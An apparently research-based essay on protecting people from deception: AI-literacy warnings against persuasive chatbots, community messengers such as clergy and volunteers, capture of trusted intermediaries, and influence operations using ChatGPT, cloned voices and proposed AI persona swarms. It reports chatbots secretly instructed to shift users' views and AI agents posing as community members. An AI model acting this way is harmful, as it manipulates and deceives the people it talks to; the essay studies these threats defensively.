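One simple lesson is that somebody may have instructed a chatbot to persuade you. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested the effect of teaching this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a short warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

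In one experiment, participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the participant's initial position, or in a random direction if that position was near the middle.

Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 60%. This figure averages the percentage reductions across topics and styles of argument. When the researchers averaged the results in points instead, the warning reduced the change by about 2 points out of 100. The average change without a warning was 8.4 points, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter by this measure. The 8.4 is very uncertain because attitudes changed much more on some topics than on others. The warning clearly helped, but saying it cut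 the change by half may overstate its effect.

Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this didn't make the warning significantly more effective. This helps librarians, who will rarely know what instructions a company has given its chatbot. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, quoting the real instructions roughly halved the chatbot's effect, but a general statement about what chatbots can be told to do may provide much of the same protection.

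A warning like this may also help against a chatbot that misleads with carefully chosen true statements, because someone who expects a one-sided case has a reason to ask for the other side. Fact-checking can miss this kind of deception.

People taught to resist manipulation may also resist accurate information, as participants did after the bias warning that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested. Orchinik and Rand's warning didn't significantly reduce participants' trust in AI generally, but they tested it only on contested political questions, where there are usually decent arguments on both sides, and not on a chatbot that was correcting a false belief.

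### Practice with persuasion

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate lesson, a game in which players act as a language model during its training. They predict the next word in a sentence, imitate sample answers, and learn to choose responses that earn a higher reward. Along the way, they produce persuasive messages and see how a model can use emotion or personal details to influence someone.

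The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Participants then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to a charity, another tried to get money for no stated reason, and the third helped them book a hotel while giving certain hotels a "featured" label. Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than people who watched the video. Odds differ from percentages, so if half of the video group had been persuaded, the equivalent figure for players would be about 37%.

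The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), so the real effect could be much smaller. Players were also less likely to give money to the charity, which raises the same concern about useful persuasion. Players who did give to the charity gave more than donors who had watched the video, while players who paid the chatbot with no stated cause paid less than the video group did. That might mean the game helped people tell a good request from a bad one, but these comparisons include only the few people who paid.

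People can also learn to recognise the techniques that false claims share. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), Guo, Ye and colleagues used AI to analyse 214,646 claims in 51 languages that professional fact-checkers had examined, and sorted the techniques into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories, fear and invented information often appeared together.

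The researchers then tested a short lesson about these techniques on 749 US adults. The version they expected to work best included practice on three claims and a reminder that a claim can use a persuasive technique and still be true. Participants rated how believable 20 claims were, from 1 to 7. AI wrote all the false claims.

The full lesson didn't significantly improve discernment overall. It widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no lesson, which could easily be chance. The gap widened by 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics but hardly changed on familiar ones. Belief in true claims stayed the same, so the lesson didn't make people more cynical. These results are modest, but people most need help with unfamiliar claims, because they can't rely on what they already know.

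After the lesson, participants named one of the techniques in only 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% among people who had no lesson. The Bihar students also had trouble recalling the definitions they had learned, although their judgement improved. A quiz on terms would therefore be a poor test of whether a library class had worked.

The participants in this experiment read short claims and didn't talk to a chatbot. Recognising an appeal to fear in one sentence is easier than noticing one in a friendly 14-minute conversation with dozens of factual claims. In a class, learners could practise by talking to a chatbot with secret instructions to change their minds, then reading the instructions together and looking for what the chatbot left out. A debriefing by an AI worked well in the experiment by Costello and colleagues. The exercise would also need to include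 some honest chatbots, so that learners don't decide to reject everything.

### Warnings that have to last

In both of Orchinik and Rand's experiments, participants read the warning just before a conversation and reported their attitudes right after it. Someone who hears the same warning at the library in March may not remember it when a chatbot recommends an investment in June. The Bihar results show that the effects of lessons can last for months, but those students had repeated sessions and homework.

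The main advantage of having a librarian give the warning may be that they could repeat it whenever someone asks for help with a chatbot. Learners may also pay more attention to someone they know. Orchinik and Rand didn't test either possibility, because everyone who got the warning read it on a screen. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign some library branches to have librarians give the warning in person and others to have visitors read the same words. A month later, visitors from both groups would talk to a mix of honest and misleading chatbots.

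Even a warning that people remember helps only if they know they are dealing with AI. Everyone in those experiments knew, but the retired woman thinks the patient voice on the phone belongs to a bank employee, so a lesson about chatbots may never come to mind. A rule that works whoever is on the line would protect her better, such as hanging up and calling the number on her card whenever someone asks her to move money.

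## What do clergy, mentors and civic groups change?

Religious leaders and local volunteers can change what people do, sometimes after officials have tried and failed. There is much less evidence that they make people harder to deceive, and none of it involves a persuasive AI. They could still help people follow a rule like hanging up and calling the number on the bank card. Many people already know that rule but find it hard to follow while a frightening caller is telling them not to.

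### Sharing a faith with an expert

An expert can gain a religious audience's trust by mentioning a shared faith. Chu, Pink and Willer (2021), in *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts*, recruited 1,765 American Christians who were at least moderately religious and unvaccinated against COVID-19. Participants read a short biography of Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, watched a video of him answering questions about the vaccines, and read an essay about doctors' support for them. For a randomly chosen group, the biography also identified Collins as a Christian, he began the video by declaring his trust in Jesus, and the essay added figures on how many medical experts are people of faith.

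These additions raised trust in Collins by 8.4 points out of 100, and the belief that he shared participants' values by 14.2. Participants' intention to get vaccinated rose by only 1.5 points, and their willingness to encourage friends and family to do the same by 1.7. The effects were larger among the most religious participants. The researchers didn't track who was later vaccinated, so the practical benefit could be very small.

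Collins shared the participants' religion, but he was an expert rather than their pastor. Chu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because clergy seldom know much about how a disease spreads or how safe a vaccine is. Clergy seldom know much about voice cloning either, so a church that wants to warn its members about it might do well to ask someone in the congregation who works in a bank's fraud department to give the warning.

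A local resident's greeting can affect how people respond to health advice. Armand, Augsburg and colleagues (2024), in *Religious proximity and misinformation*, sent recorded voice messages to slum residents in Lucknow and Kanpur, two Indian cities with a history of tension between Hindus and Muslims. A local resident introduced each message with a Hindu or a Muslim greeting, chosen at random. The rest of the message was either a doctor's advice about COVID-19 or Bollywood gossip. When the greeting matched the listener's religion, people listened to 13.3% more of the doctor's message and reported following more of the advice. Compared with people who heard the doctor's message after the other greeting, they were also 4.6% less inclined to agree with false claims from members of their own religion.

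This comes closer to showing protection against deception than most studies of religious messengers do. But the doctor's messages also made people less likely to check whether information was true. Armand and colleagues think listeners felt more confident about dismissing falsehoods on their own. A trusted intermediary could have the same effect, which would do harm if the intermediary were wrong.

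### Sermons and loudspeakers

Trials with clergy have produced results ranging from very large effects to none. Researchers in Tanzania taught church leaders about circumcision, which reduces men's risk of getting HIV (Downs, Mwakisole and colleagues, 2017, *Educating religious leaders to promote uptake of male circumcision in Tanzania*). A team in Pakistan asked imams to support a COVID-19 information campaign (Avdeenko, Gärtner and colleagues, 2025, *The Power of Faith*). Another in Nigeria trained traditional and religious leaders to promote childhood vaccination (Oyo-Ita, Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues, 2021, *Effects of engaging communities in decision-making and action*).

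| Trial | What the researchers randomised | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Downs and colleagues | 16 villages | 52.8% of men and boys circumcised during the campaign, compared with 29.5% |
| Avdeenko and colleagues | 886 villages | People 4.2 pp less likely to work outside the home; no change in mask-wearing or hand-washing |
| Oyo-Ita and colleagues | 8 local government areas | No detectable effect on the share of children up to date with vaccines |

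The Tanzanian church leaders had to overcome a false belief among many Christians in the region, who thought of circumcision as a Muslim practice and suspected that the government's programme was an attempt to convert them. All 16 villages received the health ministry's usual campaign. In half of them, the researchers also invited leaders from every Christian denomination to a one-day seminar taught by a pastor and a clinician, then met them every two weeks during the campaign. The leaders decided for themselves how to raise the subject in church.

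An effect of 23 percentage points across whole villages is large, given that the figure includes men who never went to church. The estimate is imprecise, though, because there were only 16 villages. The odds of circumcision were 3.2 times as high in the villages with seminars, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.3. The effort was also intensive, as the team trained 1,194 leaders, about one for every 49 men and boys in those villages.

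The Pakistani trial separated the effect of the message from that of the messenger more clearly. Some villages received no information. In others, a local charity phoned residents with advice about COVID-19. In a third group, residents got the calls and the village imam repeated the main points over the mosque loudspeaker. Two months later, the calls alone had not detectably changed behaviour, but where imams had added their support, men worked outside the home less and met fewer people.

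These men knew no more about the virus than men in the other villages, but they were more worried about infecting others. Women in the same villages learned more but didn't change their behaviour. The imams therefore seem to have given men a reason to act on what they already knew, as a friend's reminder to vote does. People in villages with loudspeaker announcements also heard the message more often. Avdeenko and colleagues accept that repetition may explain part of the effect, but they found no sign that hearing more announcements made a difference.

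In Nigeria, the researchers trained 23 leaders in each of four areas, in eight sessions over 18 months. More children received at least one vaccine, and more got their measles vaccine on time, but the share who were fully up to date did not detectably improve. The programme also trained health workers and revived local health committees, so the gains can't be attributed to the leaders alone. The results may differ from Tanzania's because circumcision takes a single decision, while keeping a child's vaccines up to date takes repeated visits over two years. Protecting someone from manipulation is probably more like keeping vaccines up to date, because new scams and chatbots keep arriving.

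Leaders' influence also depends on the quality of the services they recommend. *Religious leaders' perspectives on childhood immunization in Bauchi State, Nigeria* reports interviews with 22 leaders, who said that people accepted vaccination more readily when clinics were respectful and reliable. Similarly, if a pastor tells people to ring their bank and the bank leaves them on hold for an hour, some will go back to a scammer who answers immediately.

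Religious leaders themselves may be fairly easy to persuade. Innovations for Poverty Action describes a July 2020 trial in Pakistan in which researchers randomly assigned 819 religious leaders to different phone calls about COVID-19. Leaders who received a persuasive call were 25% more likely to tell worshippers to wear masks, as the government required. Religious arguments worked no better on them than secular ones. Members of the public seem to respond differently. The University of Oxford's *Changing health beliefs and behaviour during the COVID-19 outbreak in Pakistan* summarises a separate experiment in which text messages with a religious opening were more effective than those with any other opening. Messages with no opening had no significant effect on the number of precautions people took.

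Much of the other writing on clergy and vaccines describes what they did without measuring the result. According to *Public health partnerships with faith-based organizations to support vaccination uptake*, a 2024 review, leaders got vaccinated in front of their congregations, quoted scripture and signed joint statements with health agencies. In the United States, Black pastors worked with Black doctors on messages about COVID-19 vaccines. In July 2022, Black Americans still had lower vaccination rates than other groups in most states with data, according to *Emphasizing Science*, but the gap might have been wider without the pastors.

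### Neighbours whom people could hold to account

During the Ebola epidemic of 2014–15, Liberia's government had to persuade people who suspected it of inventing the disease. *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings* (Tsai, Morse and Blair, 2020) reports that 38% of surveyed residents of the capital, Monrovia, said they had believed at the start of the epidemic that Ebola was a lie to attract foreign money. Health ministry staff who went door to door met disbelief and violence. One rumour was that the government was sending strangers to poison wells.

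The government then recruited volunteers to visit households in their own communities. They received one or two days of training and a campaign T-shirt, vest or badge. In December 2014, the researchers interviewed 1,188 people in 78 communities and compared the roughly 40% who remembered a visit with neighbours who didn't.

People who had received a visit were 9 percentage points more likely to trust the health ministry. They were also 10 points less likely to have attended a public gathering in the previous two weeks, while such gatherings were banned. Support for burial by government workers, which went against local custom, was 26 points higher. There was no detectable difference in how many people broke the curfew.

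These visits were not randomly assigned. The volunteers tried to reach every home but there were too many, so Tsai and colleagues argue that chance largely determined who got a visit. In support of this, people with and without visits were similar in age, education, income and past voting, although fewer women reported a visit. People who trusted the government more in December were also no more likely to get a visit over the next three months. Still, respondents reported both the visits and their own behaviour, and some may have given the answers they thought a good citizen should give.

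Only 30% of those who remembered a visit had known the volunteers beforehand, so friendship alone probably doesn't explain why people changed their minds. The communities had 3,000 to 5,000 people, many of them newcomers, and some residents threw stones at the volunteers. To find out what had persuaded people, the researchers interviewed about 80 of them in 40 communities.

The volunteers described making themselves easy to watch and punish. "They were like guarantors for a loan," Tsai says in MIT's *How door-to-door canvassing slowed an epidemic*. One volunteer, accused of selling people to the government, replied that he still wore slippers and that his neighbours would have seen his life improve if he were being paid. Others showed residents where they lived, wrote their phone numbers on walls, or named the school or church where they could be found.

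Economists call this costly signalling. A signal is convincing if a liar would lose much more by sending it than an honest person would. Giving out your address carries little risk if your advice is sound, but someone who really was poisoning wells would risk drawing a mob to their house. The volunteers could therefore earn trust in a few weeks, without the librarian's twenty years of acquaintance.

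The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the visits worked. Most of the people interviewed had taken part in the campaign, so they were explaining their own success. The researchers also didn't compare volunteers who gave out their addresses with volunteers who kept them private. Accountability gives volunteers a reason to be honest, but it doesn't stop them from passing on bad information they believe.

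The idea still helps distinguish the librarian from the caller. If the librarian gives the retired woman bad advice, the woman can come back on Monday and complain, and other people at the library will hear about it. She can't hold the caller accountable this way. She could ask where to find him tomorrow, but a scammer can make up an address, so asking protects her only if she waits and checks the answer.

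### Peers who set an example

A group can also influence its members by changing what seems normal. Princeton University's *Students With Influence Over Peers Reduce School Bullying by 30 Percent* (2016) describes an experiment in 56 New Jersey middle schools by Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow, who randomly chose half of the schools for a year-long programme called Roots. They asked all 24,191 students in the 56 schools to name up to ten schoolmates they chose to spend time with, then invited 22 to 30 students in each Roots school to campaign against conflict in their own words.

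These students signed posters and hung them around the school, posted on Instagram, and gave orange wristbands to classmates they saw helping someone or intervening in a dispute. Each group included some of the most connected students in the school, but only the researchers knew which ones. Teachers probably wouldn't have picked all of these well-connected students, since some were involved in the school's conflicts.

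Princeton announced a 30% fall in disciplinary reports. A later *Correction* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2018) reduced this to 25%, because the original figure came from dividing an effect adjusted for students' characteristics by an unadjusted average, after rounding both. The *Correction* also notes that the overall effect was not statistically significant, so the programme may have done less than either figure implies. Conflict fell most in schools where the group contained a higher proportion of well-connected students, a more useful finding for choosing intermediaries.

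A town could use the same method by asking residents who they would show a strange message to, then offering training to the people they name. Some might be hairdressers or talkative neighbours a committee would not have thought of.

The norms are harder to transfer because people rarely see a neighbour hang up on a scammer, whereas students can see a wristband or a fight in a corridor. A seniors' group could make these responses more visible by having members describe the calls they get, including the ones that nearly fooled them. That might also reduce the embarrassment that keeps victims quiet. Both suggestions are inferences from an experiment with teenagers that didn't study deception.

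### Mentors for people drawn to extremism

Mentoring someone drawn to an extremist group is closer to countering manipulation, because a recruiter may be trying to persuade the same person at the same time. A mentor can offer company, practical help and another account of what the group wants. Few controlled evaluations exist, so it is unclear how often this works.

The effect of mentoring is hard to measure, partly because people who accept a mentor may already have doubts about the group. Officials are also reluctant to deny help at random to someone they consider dangerous. And violence is rare even among people who worry the authorities. Suppose a programme gives mentors to 200 people and compares them with 200 others, 2% of whom go on to commit a violent crime. If mentoring halved the risk, two people with mentors would commit such a crime, compared with four without, a difference that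 could easily arise by chance.

Researchers could instead measure contact with the group, or whether people can explain how its recruiters operate. These outcomes are more common, so an effect would be easier to detect. Understanding how recruiters operate is also closer to what someone would need when dealing with a manipulative chatbot.

### Volunteers in parks and city programmes

Taiwan already had fact-checking websites and a chatbot for checking rumours when Melody Hsieh and Shu-huai Chang founded Fake News Cleaner in 2018. But people need to know how to find a website or add a chatbot to their phone to use these tools, and many of those most affected by false information don't, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a media literacy group in Taiwan is teaching senior citizens*. Fake News Cleaner's volunteers therefore visit people in churches, temples, parks and fishing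 villages, and the Taiwan FactCheck Center adds markets and the entrances to hiking trails.

The lessons use examples of what people see on their phones. At a church's college for seniors, a teacher used rumours from the messaging app Line, including one about a detox drink made of sweet potato leaves and milk. According to the Taipei Times (2024), many students came to the college every day, so they could discuss the lesson afterwards. The volunteers concentrate on health claims and scams. This focus fits the results in Bihar, where lessons on health also improved students' judgement of political stories.

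The Star's *In Taiwan, a group is battling fake news* (2024) reports that Fake News Cleaner had hosted more than 500 events by April 2024, with one formal employee and a team of volunteers. This shows that people will stop in a park to talk about rumours, but not that they believe fewer of them afterwards. The volunteers could find out fairly cheaply by comparing people who had attended a class with people still waiting for one.

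City programmes tend to report attendance figures. *Disinformation in the City* (Trijsburg, Ridge and colleagues, 2025) describes moderated debates in Copenhagen, where residents held up green or red cards to show what they thought of an argument. About 2,000 high school students and 2,000 adults took part. The city hoped to rebuild trust between residents, journalists and politicians, but attendance figures can't show whether it did.

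In Tennessee, nurses and Spanish-speaking nursing students trained for 15 weeks in how to respond to medical scepticism, then met Hispanic and low-income rural residents in churches, schools and community centres to talk about vaccines. They treated people's worries as legitimate before answering them. Trijsburg and colleagues call the programme a success but give no vaccination figures. They are more cautious about Maricopa County in Arizona, which tried to pre-empt false claims about the 2022 election by explaining how officials count ballots. Officials there reported mixed results, partly because voting machines broke down on election day and raised new suspicions.

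These programmes may well be effective. They have had far less money for evaluation than the trials of clergy, and a volunteer group may reasonably prefer to spend what it has on another class. But a church or union planning lessons about AI can't tell from attendance figures which programmes to copy.

### What a persuasive AI could copy

Clergy, outreach volunteers and influential students influence people partly through a shared identity, repeated contact and a sense of what other members do. A persuasive AI could imitate much of this. If one greeting makes people in Lucknow listen longer to a doctor, it could also make them listen longer to a scammer's chatbot, which can choose a greeting to suit each target. An AI can also keep in touch more often than a pastor can, and participants in the experiment by Gressel and colleagues came to trust one within a week. A persuader with enough fake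 accounts can make an opinion look common in a group chat.

Accountability is probably the hardest of these advantages to fake, because the listener must be able to find the speaker later. A congregation that teaches its members to trust people who share their faith may make them easier to deceive online, where anyone can claim to be a fellow believer. It would be safer to teach them to ask who in the congregation has met the person contacting them.

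None of these studies tested a local messenger against a skilled deceiver. Rumours were widespread in Monrovia, but the volunteers who visited homes there did not have to compete with a patient advocate who rebutted each of their points. The imams in Pakistan had to overcome indifference and the cost of missing work. The Indian studies measured belief in false claims, but only after brief messages. The evidence that clergy and civic groups can get people to take a simple precaution is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can help people through a long argument.

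### When close groups reject the truth

Close ties can also protect a false belief from correction. Chauchard and Badrinathan (2025), in *The Religious Roots of Belief in Misinformation*, found that Hindus in India who were more religious believed more false claims, as did people who were more hostile to other religions. One interviewee described forwarding messages to a Hindu chat group without knowing whether they were true, and said, "Then if many people like it, I come to know it is true." Like the retired woman, this person was checking with trusted people, but none of them had checked whether the messages were true.

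Some religious leaders add to the problem. Avdeenko and colleagues cite research on northern Nigeria, where leaders spread conspiracy theories about the polio vaccine and people boycotted the vaccination campaign. *Factors Influencing the Acceptance of COVID-19 Vaccines* reports a survey of about 750 people in Chile, in which those who trusted religious leaders more were less willing to accept annual vaccination or to have children vaccinated. This is only a correlation, and most respondents didn't trust religious leaders at all.

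Corrections from inside the group may get around some of this resistance. Chauchard and Badrinathan showed 1,600 Indian adults a WhatsApp conversation containing a false claim. In some versions, another user corrected it, sometimes with a verse from Hindu scripture about truth and morality. For conspiracy theories, adding the verse made the correction more effective, and only corrections with a verse also reduced belief in other false stories. For medical myths, corrections with a verse worked only when the chat group was also identifiably Hindu, and even then no better than an ordinary correction. The researchers suspect that beliefs about long-used traditional remedies are harder to change than belief in a conspiracy theory from the previous year.

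The verses contained no evidence about the claims, so they could probably make a mistaken correction more convincing too. The group needs to get the facts from outside. In Tanzania, a clinician taught the seminar alongside the pastor, so church leaders could ask questions about the medicine as well as the theology.

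## What happens when a trusted person is deceived or recruited?

A trusted person who believes a lie may spread it more effectively than the liar could, so anyone who wants to deceive a congregation or neighbourhood has good reason to start with the people its members consult. Capture means deceiving, paying or recruiting a trusted intermediary to use their standing to promote someone else's message. In the cases documented so far, AI has played a small part compared with money, friendship and false identities.

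In the LessWrong post *Information warfare historically revolved around human conduits*, trevor (2023) argues that propagandists have long wanted people to absorb a message and repeat it to friends, who will trust it more than they would a poster. The more articulate of these people also improve the message as they pass it on. The post suggests that AI could search social media for the people best at doing this. It offers no data, but its argument fits the two-step flow, which can carry false messages as well as true ones.

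### Fraud among people who know each other

Affinity fraud is investment fraud that spreads through a group whose members trust one another, such as a congregation or an immigrant community. The fraudster belongs to the group, or pretends to, and often wins over a respected member whose recommendation brings in the rest.

Bernard Madoff's fraud, the best-known case, collapsed in December 2008. Madoff paid existing investors with new investors' money and drew in many Jewish families and charities through personal connections. Elie Wiesel's foundation lost about $15 million. In total, investors lost more than $17 billion of the money they had put in, though many had no tie to Madoff's community. Total losses from affinity fraud are hard to calculate, partly because victims may prefer to settle the matter within the group.

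Some of the people who recommended Madoff had invested their own savings with him. Like the Liberian volunteers who told residents where they lived, they took a personal risk to back what they said. This showed that they believed in the investment, but they were wrong about it.

*Social Isolation and the Risk of Investment Fraud*, by the US brokerage regulator FINRA and other agencies, warns that scammers may exploit the trust within older people's social and support groups. It advises readers to talk to friends and family before investing and to check that a seller is licensed "even if you know them personally". The license check matters more when scammers exploit a group's trust, known as affinity fraud, because the friends may already have invested.

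Relatives can also steal directly. American Banker's *Banks get help from AARP to spot elder abuse*, an older article from the launch of the BankSafe course, reports that family members commit 60% of elder financial abuse. AARP put the average loss at $120,000. Victims in AARP's pilot had far less than that in their accounts on average, so a few very large losses may explain much of the $120,000 average.

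Financial abuse by a relative is hard to notice because many older people need a relative's help with money. FINRA's warning signs include a new and overly protective friend or caregiver, and a sudden reluctance to discuss finances. The abuser may also be the person the victim would name as a trusted contact at the bank. This kind of abuse doesn't require AI, and lessons about chatbots won't prevent it.

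Most people who pass falsehoods on to their families mean well. Priyadarshi Amar, who led the Bihar library trial, writes in Scroll.in that false information spreads through trusted family WhatsApp groups and by word of mouth. Only 19% of the students in that trial used the internet, yet more than 60% of those in the comparison group believed cow urine could cure COVID-19. Many probably heard this from people they knew, although the trial didn't trace where each belief came from.

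### Priests on paid trips to Moscow

Moldova's 2025 parliamentary election is an unusually detailed case of recruitment. About 94% of Moldovans call themselves Orthodox (Smith, *The Role of Faith-Based Messaging in Kremlin FIMI Operations*, 2026), and most of them belong to a church under Moscow's authority. The Jerusalem Post's *Holy war* (2025), a Reuters investigation, describes how several hundred people, mainly priests, accepted free trips to Moscow between June and October 2024.

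One of them, Mihai Bicu, told Reuters that his group visited holy sites and heard lectures about a morally corrupt West. They then received debit cards from a Russian state bank. Their hosts asked them to create social media channels for their parishes and to persuade parishioners to vote against Moldova's pro-Western leaders in a coming referendum. After returning home, Bicu received about $1,200, more than twice the average monthly income. He said the hosts had promised more to priests who did as they asked.

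Others dispute parts of this account. A second priest showed Reuters his card but said the money came without conditions. Archbishop Marchel, a leading figure in the Moldovan church, said the cards were for buying religious items and the channels were a local initiative. However, four other priests said they had heard from many colleagues that the money depended on promoting pro-Russian views. A New York Times investigation based partly on thousands of documents also found that Moscow had paid hundreds of priests, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal.

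Reuters counted 86 new Telegram channels in the name of Moldovan parishes, with about 11,500 subscribers in total, or roughly 130 each. More than three quarters relied heavily on posts from one national channel called Salt and Light. Ten days before the election, 39 of the parish channels carried the same message about a "fateful choice". A parishioner who doubted the message could have checked a neighboring parish's channel, found it there too, and taken this as confirmation.

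Some parishes seem to have lost control of their channels. At one church in Balti, a member of the parish team said an IT specialist from abroad had helped set up the channel. Political posts then appeared that nobody on the team had written. The team deleted the posts, but new ones appeared, and the list of administrators included a stranger. Subscribers had no easy way to tell that these posts didn't come from their church.

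Paying a priest doesn't guarantee results. Bicu kept the $1,200 but never ran the campaign. A few weeks later, he left for the rival Orthodox church linked to Romania over disagreements about money and appointments in his diocese. Smith also cites anecdotal reports that political sermons drove parishioners away. The governing pro-European party kept its majority in 2025, but nobody knows how people would have voted without the campaign.

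Smith reports that the operators also moved from paying clergy directly to building a network of trusted religious figures and lay activists, who mixed devotional material with political messages. DFRLab's *Targeting the faithful* (2025) describes a network on Facebook, YouTube, Telegram and TikTok that at first seemed to share only general religious content, much like the slow start of a romance-baiting scam.

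### Researchers who didn't know their employer

People can also serve someone else's message without knowing it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation it calls Dark Clark. The operation ran a research organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). It recruited people in Latin America who apparently "had no idea" they were working for Russians.

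The operatives hired and paid these researchers under the name Mia Clark, according to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. The center published more than 60 articles, much of it original research done in good faith. Asking the researchers who paid them and whether they had ever met that person would have been more useful than asking whether they were honest, which would have revealed nothing.

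The same operatives said they had deceived schools in Peru by posing as a regional education authority and asking them to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place, and a Polish report about it led a member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The teachers presumably thought they were following official instructions. A call to the education authority's published number could have exposed the trick.

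Much of what OpenAI knows comes from reports that the operatives wrote for their superiors with ChatGPT's help, and the operatives sometimes took credit for things they hadn't done. The school event and the Polish reaction are better established, because news outlets covered them separately. Local people gave the operation much of its credibility. The operatives also generated some fake documents with AI, but NPR reports that this was a minority of their work.

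### Cloned voices and invented neighbours

Imitating a trusted person may be cheaper than recruiting one. Voice-cloning software, which was used to make the fake Biden robocall, can copy someone's speech from a recording. Clergy may be particularly easy to imitate because many churches post sermons online. A parishioner who would ignore a stranger's plea for money might respond to the same plea in their pastor's voice.

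Fraudsters can also use experts' names without their knowledge. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the institute's website that were linked to named experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, about migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Brandt's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the site also listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. Few people saw the campaign's social media posts. A message to any of these experts would have been enough to raise doubts about the institute.

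Invented community members are harder to check because there is no real person to contact. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on Africa, describes how someone could combine names, accents, clothing, religious symbols and shared political memories to make an AI persona seem to belong to a particular community. The paper presents this as plausible but doesn't claim that anyone has yet done it.

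*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns about large groups of such personas. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. A swarm could join a community, take part in its ordinary conversations for months, and then make a fringe opinion look common. Identical posts often exposed older bot networks, as they did the Moldovan parish channels, but a swarm could word each message differently.

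Past campaigns give some reason to doubt how much this would achieve. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 influence operation on the platform, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. But they argue that AI removes some of the limits on cost and speed that held human operators back. Their warnings depend on how platforms respond, and a swarm would still have to get people to pay attention, which was also a problem for the hidden chatbot campaign in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

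### What code words and calling back can't stop

A family can agree on a code word that a caller must give before anyone sends money. If a caller who sounds like her grandson says he is in jail, a grandmother asks for the word. Cloning the grandson's voice doesn't give the scammer the word, so the check works even if the imitation is perfect.

A family code word fails if the family chose it in a chat that the scammer can read, or if the scammer has already tricked another relative into revealing it. A grandmother may also forget to ask for the word when she hears what sounds like her grandson crying. A scammer can avoid the question by posing as the grandson's lawyer, who wouldn't be expected to know the word. Code words are also impractical for a pastor with 300 parishioners, because a word that 300 people know won't stay secret for long.

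Calling back on a known number needs no preparation. The grandmother hangs up and rings the number she has always used for her grandson, or the retired woman rings the one on her bank card. This defeats a cloned voice and a faked caller ID if the number didn't come from the caller. But it doesn't help if a criminal has taken over the grandson's phone account. Scammers also often say beforehand that his phone is broken or that the police have taken it, so an unanswered call may make the story more believable.

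Both habits let people confirm who is speaking, but not whether that person is right. A parishioner who called a recruited priest would have reached the real priest, who might have repeated the message he was paid to spread. An investor's friend would have known the code word and still recommended Madoff. People also need some way to judge the claim itself.

### When asking makes things worse

Advice from a trusted person carries a risk because their endorsement can make a false offer more convincing. A simple model shows how good an adviser must be for someone to benefit from asking them.

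Let p be the probability that someone accepts a false offer when deciding alone, and q the probability that they accept it if an adviser endorses it. The adviser spots the falsehood with probability d, and spotting it always stops the loss. If the adviser misses it, which happens with probability 1 − d, they endorse the offer. The probability of a loss after asking is therefore (1 − d)q, and asking helps only if

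(1 − d)q < p.

Dividing both sides by q and rearranging gives

d > 1 − p/q.

Suppose the retired woman would accept 30% of false offers alone and 60% of those the librarian endorsed. Then p/q is 0.5, so the librarian must spot more than half of false offers to help her. The table shows what would happen to 100 people in the same position. These figures are all invented for illustration.

| What they do | People who lose money |
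|---|---|
| Decide alone | 30 |
| Ask an adviser who spots 70% of false offers | 18 |
| Ask an adviser who spots 50% | 30 |
| Ask an adviser who spots 20% | 48 |
| Ask an adviser whom the scammer has recruited | 60 |

The condition is easier to meet for people who are easily deceived. If q is still 60%, someone who would accept 54% of false offers alone needs an adviser who spots only 10% of them, while someone who would accept only 6% needs one who spots more than 90%. A cautious person can therefore be worse off deferring to a trusting friend, although they might also give the friend's endorsement less weight.

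The model uses the pessimistic assumption that advisers endorse every falsehood they fail to spot. A librarian could instead say "I can't tell." If she said this about half the falsehoods she missed, and people then decided as they would have alone, she would need to spot only a third of false offers to be worth asking. If she never endorsed anything she hadn't checked, asking her would help even if she spotted very few. Training intermediaries to admit uncertainty may therefore be almost as useful as training them to recognise every scam, and it may be easier.

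The model leaves out other things too. People sometimes ignore good warnings, so d should count only the falsehoods that an adviser both spots and persuades the person to reject. Walking to the library takes the woman away from the caller, which may protect her whatever the librarian thinks. An overcautious adviser might also persuade her to refuse an honest offer. The values of d for librarians or pastors facing AI-run scams are unknown, so the model can't show whether asking them helps on average.

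### When one campaign reaches both people

Correlated error reduces d. The scammers could also have sent local libraries a convincing notice, apparently from the bank, saying that the bank was moving threatened savings to "safe" accounts. The librarian would then have remembered the notice when the woman came in, and the librarian's honest advice could have made matters worse.

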